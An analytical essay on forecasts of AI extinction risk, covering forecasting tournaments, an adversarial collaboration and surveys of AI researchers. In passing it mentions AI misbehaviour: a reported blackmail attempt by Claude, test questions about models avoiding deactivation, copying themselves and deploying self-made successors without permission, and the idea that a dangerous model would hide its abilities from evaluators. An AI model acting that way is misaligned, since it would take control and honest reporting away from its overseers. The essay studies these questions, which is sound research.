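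Karger had expected an unclear result. In 2024, before the forecasts were scored, he said that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had made similar short-run forecasts. When two sides predict the same thing, the outcome can't favor either one, because the likelihood ratio is 1. Epoch AI found a similar pattern among people with short and long timelines.

The test was also weak. The resolved questions covered bioweapons and hydrogen as well as AI, and people didn't all answer the same ones. This made individual scores noisy, which could have hidden a modest correlation between accuracy and beliefs about risk. A commenter on the institute's 2023 announcement pointed out that a few of the best performers in other forecasting contests gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was tiny and that the observation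 might reflect confirmation bias.

The AI questions alone look better for the more worried group. It is tempting to say that the superforecasters were wrong about AI and that their 0.38% should therefore be ignored. A survey after the tournament shows why this doesn't follow. It asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy just as much, arrives by 2070:

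| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By AI, by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

(The first row differs from the earlier table because not everyone answered the survey.)

If the benchmark results had convinced the typical superforecaster that AGI was certain to arrive by 2070, their estimate of the risk from AI by 2100 should, by their own answers, have risen to about 1%. That is still only half of what the experts estimated without that assumption. Most of the disagreement is about what happens after AI becomes powerful, and an AI's gold medal in mathematics is little evidence about that. These superforecasters resemble the sceptic who doubts the second step of the argument for AI risk much more than the first.

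But going from 0.225% to 1% is more than a fourfold increase. A superforecaster who was badly surprised by AI's progress and reports exactly the same risk as before should be able to explain why it didn't change, even if a low estimate is still right. The 1% may also be too low a ceiling, because it covers AGI arriving at any time up to 2070. If AGI arrives around 2030, people will have much less time to make it safe than if it arrives in 2069.

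The surprise may also matter through the general belief that the world changes slowly. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI, which the tournament defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. They disagreed much more about the consequences. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The superforecasters' position is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology.

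Expecting slow change is usually right, and it is part of what makes superforecasters accurate. But people who expect slow change also expect slow progress on benchmarks, so fast progress is evidence against their view. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to a slow world, in which AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, and a 20% chance to a fast world, in which the risk is 1.5%. Their overall estimate is 0.38%, the same as the superforecasters' median. If AI's benchmark results are three times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one, the probability of the fast world rises to about 43% and the estimate of extinction rises to 0.7%. Even if the results were 65 times as likely, the estimate would rise only to 1.4%.

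The figures for the two worlds are invented, but they show how a badly wrong forecast can nearly double someone's estimate of the risk and still leave them a sceptic. The size of the change also depends on how much their scepticism relied on expecting slow AI progress. Someone who was sceptical mainly because it would be hard to kill people in the Sahara has learned almost nothing about the risk from the mathematical olympiad result.

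On climate questions, expecting slow change was a better guide than the experts' optimism about hydrogen and carbon capture, so the evidence weakens that expectation mainly for AI. It also matters which rule of thumb people were using. "Things stay much the same" and "trends continue" give similar forecasts for most of the world, but very different ones where a trend is already steep, as it was for language models. Neither helps much in forecasting extinction, which has no trend to continue.

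The benchmark results don't support the experts' 3% either, and the experts gave the AI outcomes an average probability of only about a quarter.

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, and if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one. Either result will be about AI capability rather than risk. To find questions that would do more to change people's estimates of the risk itself, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about it even more sharply.

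## The 2023 search for evidence that would move both sides

The 22 people worked together online for eight weeks in April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. Eleven were sceptics: nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction by AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of them, and the organisers expected each to put the risk above 10%.

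In an adversarial collaboration like this one, opponents try to agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. The organisers asked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030 and be as informative as possible about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

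The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' fell from 25% to 20%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) considers four explanations for the remaining gap. The groups might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about something deeper than AI.

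### Did they understand each other?

Some readers of the 2022 results had suspected that the superforecasters never absorbed the case for AI risk. This time the organisers gave the sceptics a reading list and three one-hour sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent, in which each tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

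At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. Both groups reported, for instance, that sceptics think killing everyone is hard and that the case for risk is mostly theoretical. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the concerned group's first point, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

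Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because people can repeat an argument without seeing why others find it convincing. Three of the eleven concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the sceptics, and people in both groups complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

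The arguments caused only part of the small changes in participants' estimates. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had taken the risk more seriously than they expected. Another had learned that they had overestimated how often early humans wiped out other human species. Among the sceptics, one raised their estimate after noticing that most people's were higher, and another changed theirs to correct a typing error.

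The medians also make the groups look more separate than they were. The least worried member of the concerned group gave a final estimate of 2.4%, and the most worried sceptic gave 2%.

Adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't reliably change minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents, while the 22 people in the 2023 project had little besides arguments.

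### What a crux is worth

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the best of them into questions with a yes-or-no answer. For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and their estimate of the risk if the answer was "yes". The organisers could then work out the estimate for a "no", because today's estimate has to equal the average of the two later ones:

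risk now = P(yes) × risk if yes + P(no) × risk if no

Suppose someone puts the risk at 20%, thinks a "yes" has a 30% chance, and would raise their estimate to 30% if the answer were "yes". After a "no", their estimate must fall to (0.20 − 0.3 × 0.30) ÷ 0.7, or about 15.7%. If it would stay at 20% after a "no", the average estimate they expect to hold afterward is above 20%, so their current estimate should already be higher.

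One sceptic had put the risk at one in 100 million, but said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their mind, almost certainly towards a higher risk. They then realised that this might mean their forecast was too low, and multiplied it by ten. They later raised it by another factor of ten, with "very little in the way of logic".

The same rule limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A sceptic who expects only small updates therefore isn't necessarily closed-minded.

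To rank the questions, the organisers used the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A question's value to someone is how much they expect its answer to improve their score on the catastrophe question. If an answer moves their estimate from p to q, the expected improvement is

q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

and the value of the question is the average of this over "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely each is. In the example above, using natural logarithms, a "yes" is worth 0.0282 and a "no" 0.0061, for an average of 0.0127. Knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.500. The question is therefore worth about 2.5% of the maximum, and the concerned group's best question resolving by 2030 was worth about as much to its median member.

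Logarithms suit this problem because they account for proportional changes. A move from 15% to 18% is larger in percentage points than a move from 0.1% to 0.2%, but it may matter less because the smaller move doubles the risk.

### The best questions for 2030

METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question most likely to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

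Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael would disagree more after a "yes" and less after a "no". The organisers weighted the two cases using a probability of about 22% for a "yes", a compromise between Blake's and Yael's estimates. This gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than now. The published reduction is 5.35%, slightly more than simple subtraction gives, because the organisers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

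The reduction is small partly because neither Yael nor Blake expects their own estimate to change on average. If they agreed on the chance of a "yes", the expected gap in percentage points would equal today's gap, as long as Yael stayed the more worried of the two. The whole one-point reduction comes from using a lower probability of "yes" than Yael's own. A crux narrows a gap in expectation mainly when people disagree about what will happen, but Blake and Yael disagree much more about what it would mean. Either answer could still change the gap by much more than one point.

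Other questions mattered a lot to one group and little to the other. These are the group medians for some of them:

| Question, resolving by 2030 | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance of "yes" | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
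| Superforecasters' median for extinction by AI reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may come from different people and don't have to balance.)

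Each group's most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation than conformity. If people whose reasoning you trust become much more worried by 2030, they have probably seen something that would worry you too. The sceptics didn't extend this trust to alignment researchers. One sceptic, called Gus, said these researchers think so differently that if they can't convince him now, he isn't sure he should follow them later. This question would therefore be expected to widen the gap between the two groups, by about 10% for the median pair.

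Six questions had no value to the median person in either group. Two of them were whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI before releasing it.

Participants also disagreed about whether a given event would be good or bad news. If METR found the three abilities, Kim, a sceptic, would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.02% to 5%, while Ume, who was concerned, would lower theirs from 60% to 3%. Ume thought that a dangerous system clever enough to pass such a test would probably hide its abilities, so one that displayed them would probably be aligned. Participants also split over what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten thought it would mean a higher risk, eight a lower one, and four no change. Such growth could show that AI had become extremely powerful, or that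 people had learned to control it.

These conditional forecasts are fragile, and people may not be able to predict how they will react to news. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on a question about two escalating disasters caused by AI, their median estimate of the risk if the answer turned out to be yes was 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. The concerned group also expected most of the policy questions to have little effect on their estimates, yet some members lowered theirs that spring because of how politicians and the public were responding.

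### Both groups expect powerful AI

The most puzzling result is that both groups thought "powerful AI" would probably arrive by 2100, which sounds as if it should have been their main dispute. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%. Powerful AI here means AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

These sceptics weren't relying on a technical plateau, so news about AI's abilities can't do much to close the gap. If AI can cause a catastrophe only once it is powerful in this sense, someone who becomes certain that it will arrive should divide their risk estimate by the probability they had given to its arrival:

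- Sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%
- Concerned: 20% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%

Both groups become slightly more worried, and the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 23. A sceptic who accepts every new breakthrough and still puts the risk near 0.1% may have expected them.

This calculation is only a rough guide. It treats each group's medians as if they belonged to one person, and it ignores both catastrophes caused by weaker AI and the date when powerful AI arrives. Arrival in 2030 would leave 70 years for something to go wrong before 2100, compared with ten if it came in 2090. Suppose a sceptic had thought every arrival date between 2023 and 2100 equally likely and the risk proportional to the years remaining. Learning that powerful AI would arrive in 2030 would then raise their estimate from 0.13% to about 0.24%. An early arrival might also leave too little time for safety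 research, which could raise the risk further, but even a tenfold increase from 0.13% would take it only to 1.3%.

The 2022 tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their median when the organisers told them to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070. Dividing by a probability therefore probably understates how much sceptics would move, but not by nearly enough to bring them to 20%.

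Most of the gap must come from what the groups expect powerful AI to do. The sceptics thought dangerous goals were possible but saw no strong reason to think them likely. Several argued that violence and deception would take effort and risk retaliation for an AI too. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes, but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. The concerned participants answered that an AI with badly chosen goals could destroy people as a side effect of using the planet's resources. Some added that an AI willing to kill most people would have little reason to spare the rest.

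The difficulty of killing everyone explains part of the disagreement. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. The concerned group's estimate was 32 times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe. In percentage points, however, the gap was wider, at 31 points rather than 20.

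### A thousand years instead of 77

The groups came closest to agreeing when they considered a much longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in the median country's average life satisfaction from about 5.7 out of 10 in 2020–2022 to below 4.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
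| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives a 40% chance of a bad outcome for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. (The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each entry is a separate median.) 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presents this result as a sign that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

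Both groups gave trouble from AI a total probability of about a third, but they disagreed about what form it would take and whether anyone would survive it. For the period before 2100, the median sceptic gave 0.03% or less to each of three ways AI might cause extinction, but 4% to people using AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state. The median concerned participant gave 2% to that kind of misery and 12% to AI deliberately killing everyone.

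Although nobody has a proven record of forecasting 77 years ahead, let alone a thousand, the answers show that many sceptics doubted how soon the danger would come more than whether it existed. Both groups forecast when AI would replace people as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics said never.

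The sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but did not expect it to take over for another 350 years, and they gave several reasons for the gap. AI might outperform people in 95% of fields and still need them for the rest, just as self-driving cars needed people to handle unusual situations on the road. It would also need robots to control physical resources, and robots tend to improve more slowly than software. People might also build powerful AI but not use it widely, because it cost too much or because they decided not to. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

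These reasons can be checked before 2450. If robots improve quickly and companies hand most of their work to AI, sceptics who relied on slow adoption should move much of the risk they expect from later centuries to this one, though their estimate of the total risk over the thousand years might hardly change.

### What each side thinks needs explaining

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans, a species hundreds of thousands of years old, would die out within decades. Many large mammals died out after humans arrived, so the concerned participants thought the extraordinary claim was that people would survive alongside something much more intelligent.

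This affects how people calculate the risk. Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while people like Teshi list the things that must go right for it to survive. With four items on the list and an even chance of each, the first method gives a risk of 6.25% and the second a risk of 93.75%. People can check for this bias by making both lists and seeing whether the resulting probabilities of survival and catastrophe add up to 100%. If they don't, at least one list has the wrong probabilities or treats something as necessary when it isn't.

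The groups also differed in how much they trusted long theoretical arguments. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's post, a superforecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament argued that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. He thought supporters of such an argument should trust it less if it fails to persuade careful people with good forecasting records after many hours. He added that people working on AI safety have a motive to believe the argument for AI risk, since if it were true they would be some of the most important people in history.

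Another commenter suggested that the concerned group needed long arguments to explain why it expected a break with the past, while people who expect the world to continue much as before can point to history. The superforecaster accepted this but replied that it didn't make the long arguments any more reliable. He was more persuaded by the short argument that creating agents more powerful than ourselves could end with them in charge.

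A participant also objected to his main argument because the organisers had selected the sceptics for their disagreement, and failing to persuade such people is very different from failing to persuade randomly chosen superforecasters. By Bayes' rule, if the sceptics would have kept their views however good the arguments were, the fact that they kept them is no evidence about the arguments. The superforecaster answered that the 2022 tournament had a broader group of superforecasters, and they hadn't changed their forecasts much either. The selection was also less extreme than it sounds, because most superforecasters in that tournament met the requirement of a forecast below 1%.

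One of the two experts among the sceptics thought the group's lack of movement still meant something. The sceptics started low and could have found holes in their early thinking and gone up by a few percentage points, but they didn't. That is a fair point, but it also applies to the concerned group, whose members heard the sceptics' best arguments for eight weeks. Five of those eleven members finished with exactly the estimate they had started with.

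Another critic objected to the definition of catastrophe, which leaves out a future in which AI takes permanent control but keeps many people alive in a growing economy. He thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from an AI takeover. The organisers replied that they had tried to include such outcomes but found no satisfactory way to decide whether one had happened. Concerned people who share his expectations would look less worried in this study than they are.

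Rosenberg and colleagues don't know what causes these deeper differences. They suggest professional training, personality, social incentives and possibly motivated reasoning, but their study couldn't separate these causes.

### What has happened to the questions

At least one of the questions now appears to be answered. The mathematical question covered the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list and the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, now proved with Claude's help, is on both lists. Under the rules, a panel still has to agree that AI supplied the key pieces.

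The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so on this question the evidence favours the sceptics by two to one. That is the reverse of the olympiad result, where superforecasters did much worse than experts, although the forecasts here were ten-minute guesses by small groups. By the participants' own forecasts, the proof should hardly change anyone's view of the risk. The question was worth 0% of the maximum to the median sceptic and 0.3% to the median concerned participant. The concerned group's risk estimates were slightly lower if the answer was "yes" than if it was "no". Asking the same people again would show whether the proof changed their views.

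One question about AI improving itself was labelled "AI writes AI", but it was much stricter than that suggests. The answer would be "yes" only if an AI wrote a better AI programmer without being asked and put it to use without permission. Speeding up AI research, which AI already does, would not be enough. Every concerned participant said that a "yes" would make them more worried.

The question about alignment researchers resolves "yes" if at least three of Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk has halved. Neither Soares's 2025 book nor Christiano's September 2026 statement suggests that he is becoming less worried. If neither man halves his estimate, Nanda, Ngo and Shah would all have to halve theirs. A "no" should make the concerned group more worried and leave the sceptics' views unchanged.

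The METR question requires stronger evidence than the incidents people usually cite, such as Claude's blackmail attempt. Models must be able to avoid deactivation in realistic conditions, copy themselves and acquire resources. Neither the security holes that AI found in 2026 nor METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic shows that models can do all of this. If evaluators find all three abilities together, the median sceptic's estimate should rise about tenfold, to 1%.

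## Repeated surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

In a group of eleven, one person changing their mind can move the median. Larger surveys show shifts in opinion more reliably, as long as the questions stay the same. AI Impacts has run large surveys of AI researchers with the same questions since 2016. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel it can survey again, so a change in the average can't come from a change in who answered.

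### Earlier dates, unchanged risk

AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences, first in 2016, then in the summer of 2022 (738 respondents) and in October 2023 (2,778 respondents). ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares all three. The main question was when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them for it. To get a date, the paper fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The percentages below are medians.

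| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that they can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of the first milestone | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the long-run outcome is extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

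The first date moved by one year over six years, then by thirteen years in about fifteen months. Researchers' expectations for what would happen after that date hardly changed. In all three surveys, the median respondent also gave roughly even odds that a modern version of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct.

Most of these researchers are on neither side of the dispute. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

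Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for 21 of 32 particular tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, for an average shift of one year. But of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016. Researchers in 2023 therefore expected machines to do everything sooner than researchers in 2016 had, but expected them to do most of those 18 tasks later. The headline date for machines doing everything may reflect a general impression of the field more than forecasts for particular tasks.

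The 2023 respondents still underestimated how soon AI would advance in mathematics. They gave all but six of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The exceptions included solving a Millennium Prize problem and installing the wiring in a house. AI has since solved two of the Millennium Prize problems: the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams describes, and Navier–Stokes, which Alexander cited in his letter to Pinker.

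AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* on methods lists those results as "coming soon". The published series therefore ends in October 2023 and can't show how researchers reacted to the past three years.

### What the wording does

In 2023, the forecast date for machines doing every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task, even though jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. This gap is five times as large as the shift that made the news. Grace and colleagues don't know why it exists. People who got the occupations question had first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific workers, which may have made them think of obstacles. Only the tasks question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

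The question format also affects the forecasts. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, and others gave the probability that it would be reached by a fixed year. In 2023, answers in the first format put machines that can do every task 17 years away, and answers in the second put them 34 years away.

So 2047 is an imprecise summary of what the field believes. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests a better one, which combines answers about tasks and occupations and gives a range, from a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. The shift between surveys is more reliable than either date, because a wording that pushes answers later should do so every year. In 2023, even the question format that produced later dates gave a shorter wait than the 37 years in the combined 2022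 forecast.

Wording also affects the risk estimates. Besides the question in the table, AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In 2023, the median was 5% for both the plain version and a version limited to the next hundred years, but 10% for the version about people being unable to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so AI causing it that way can't be more probable than AI causing it at all. No individual respondent contradicted themselves, but naming a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine. A difference between 5% in one survey and 10% in another may therefore come from the wording of the questions.

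### Who answers, and who doesn't

In 2023 AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 researchers for a survey, and 15% took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the true median estimate of risk would be lower than the survey's.

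AI Impacts guesses, from what it calls a tiny informal poll, that opinions could explain about a tenth of the refusals. Suppose that is right and that all of those people would have answered below 5%. Out of 100 researchers invited, 85 don't reply, so 8.5 would be sceptics missing from the results. If the other 91.5 would answer much as the respondents did, the median for the whole group would fall at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received. The answer at that percentile was also 5%, so the median wouldn't change unless far more sceptics had refused.

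People who work on AI safety are probably more likely to reply, which would bias the results in the other direction. But when AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought "little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, their median was also 5%, so enthusiasts don't account for the overall figure.

This is more reassuring about the sample than about the estimate, because somebody who can't remember ever thinking about a subject and then gives it 5% may just be choosing a small round number. AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are probably not very reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It argues that they are still useful against the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and I think the data do refute it.

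Each survey also has different respondents. A new group that forecasts earlier dates could move the average earlier even if no individual had changed their mind. AI Impacts widened its pool from two conferences to six publication venues in 2023, but researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers, so the wider pool explains little of the 13-year shift. Newcomers to a fast-growing field could explain more of it.

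### Why the estimate could stay at 5%

Respondents answered the question in the table on the assumption that machines able to do every task will exist at some point. Becoming surer that they will exist, or expecting them sooner, therefore affects the answer only indirectly, mainly through the time left to prepare. Critics of either side could use the flat 5%, but it doesn't necessarily mean that researchers noticed how fast AI was improving and refused to draw the conclusion.

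The hundred-year version of the question does have a deadline, so an earlier arrival should raise the answer slightly. A hundred years from 2023 is 2123, which leaves 63 years for something to go wrong if the machines arrive in 2060, and 76 if they arrive in 2047. If the risk grows in proportion to those years, an estimate of 5% becomes 6%, a figure few people give in a survey.

Other changes could have cancelled out a small rise. In the same year, some concerned participants in the 22-person project lowered their estimates because governments had begun to take the risk seriously. Respondents may also not have thought hard enough for anything to change their answers. And so many people give exactly 5% that the median is hard to shift, whether by adding the missing sceptics or through new evidence.

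People who expect powerful AI can be less worried about it. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks.

The same team asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes, "our survey suggests not". The two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, because it is already here. More than half of AI Impacts' respondents thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. AI Impacts also points out that the London survey had a 4% response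 rate and excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires, so its sample is larger but not stronger.

### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Severin Field's 2025 survey suggests a different explanation for low concern: many researchers haven't encountered the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. Only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal. The least concerned were also the least familiar with concepts like this one.

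The correlation between knowing the concepts and worrying doesn't show that teaching people the concepts would make them worry. Worry may have come first and led people to read about safety, or friends or colleagues in the field may have supplied both the vocabulary and the worry. And a person who dismissed the subject for good reasons after an hour's thought would have had no need to learn its jargon.

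Other evidence counts against the simple version. In Field's sample, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 57% of respondents agreed without having heard of instrumental convergence. In AI Impacts' much larger survey, people who had barely thought about the subject gave the usual 5%. Weeks of reading and discussion barely changed the sceptics' views in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, though a typical researcher might react more strongly. Teaching the concepts to a random half of a group and comparing the two halves afterwards would test whether learning them changes people's views.

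### A panel that answers more than once

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can at least tell whether individuals have changed their minds. In the summer of 2025 its members forecast how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. They answered again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average for people who answered both times:

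| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Over nine months of rapid AI progress, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point. Some of these changes must be noise, since people rarely give exactly the same answer to a vague question twice. Noise mostly cancels out in an average, so the small average changes are more informative than the individual ones.

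The superforecasters halved their distance from the experts, from 0.36 points to 0.17. During the months of argument in the 2022 tournament, they had moved slightly away from the AI experts. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the 2022 forecasts were about extinction rather than impact, but they fit the idea that people who distrust long arguments will still respond to events.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

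One of the panel's forecasts suggests the habit continued into 2026. METR measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the spring survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is a doubling every seven months, roughly the average pace of METR's better-known 50% measure since 2019 but much slower than its pace since 2024. A doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

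Experts still expected artificial general intelligence later than people who worry about it tend to. The term here means an affordable system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100 and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. Once the 20% chance that it doesn't happen is included, the date by which the probability reaches 50% is later, probably in the late 2050s.

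A higher level on Silver's scale means a larger effect, good or bad. About 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 42% of the public. The superforecasters had also raised their forecast of AI's impact the most, while the public expected the least impact.

### How much risk faster progress would add

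A few weeks later the panel considered catastrophe directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses nearly the same definition as the 2022 tournament: more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Members estimated the chance that AI causes this under two assumptions. In the slow scenario, AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians:

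| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These answers limit how much news about progress should change a typical expert's estimate of the risk by 2100. Going from certainty about the slow scenario to certainty about the rapid one would raise that estimate by eight percentage points. If we ignore the scenarios in between, each ten-point rise in the probability of rapid progress would add 0.8 points.

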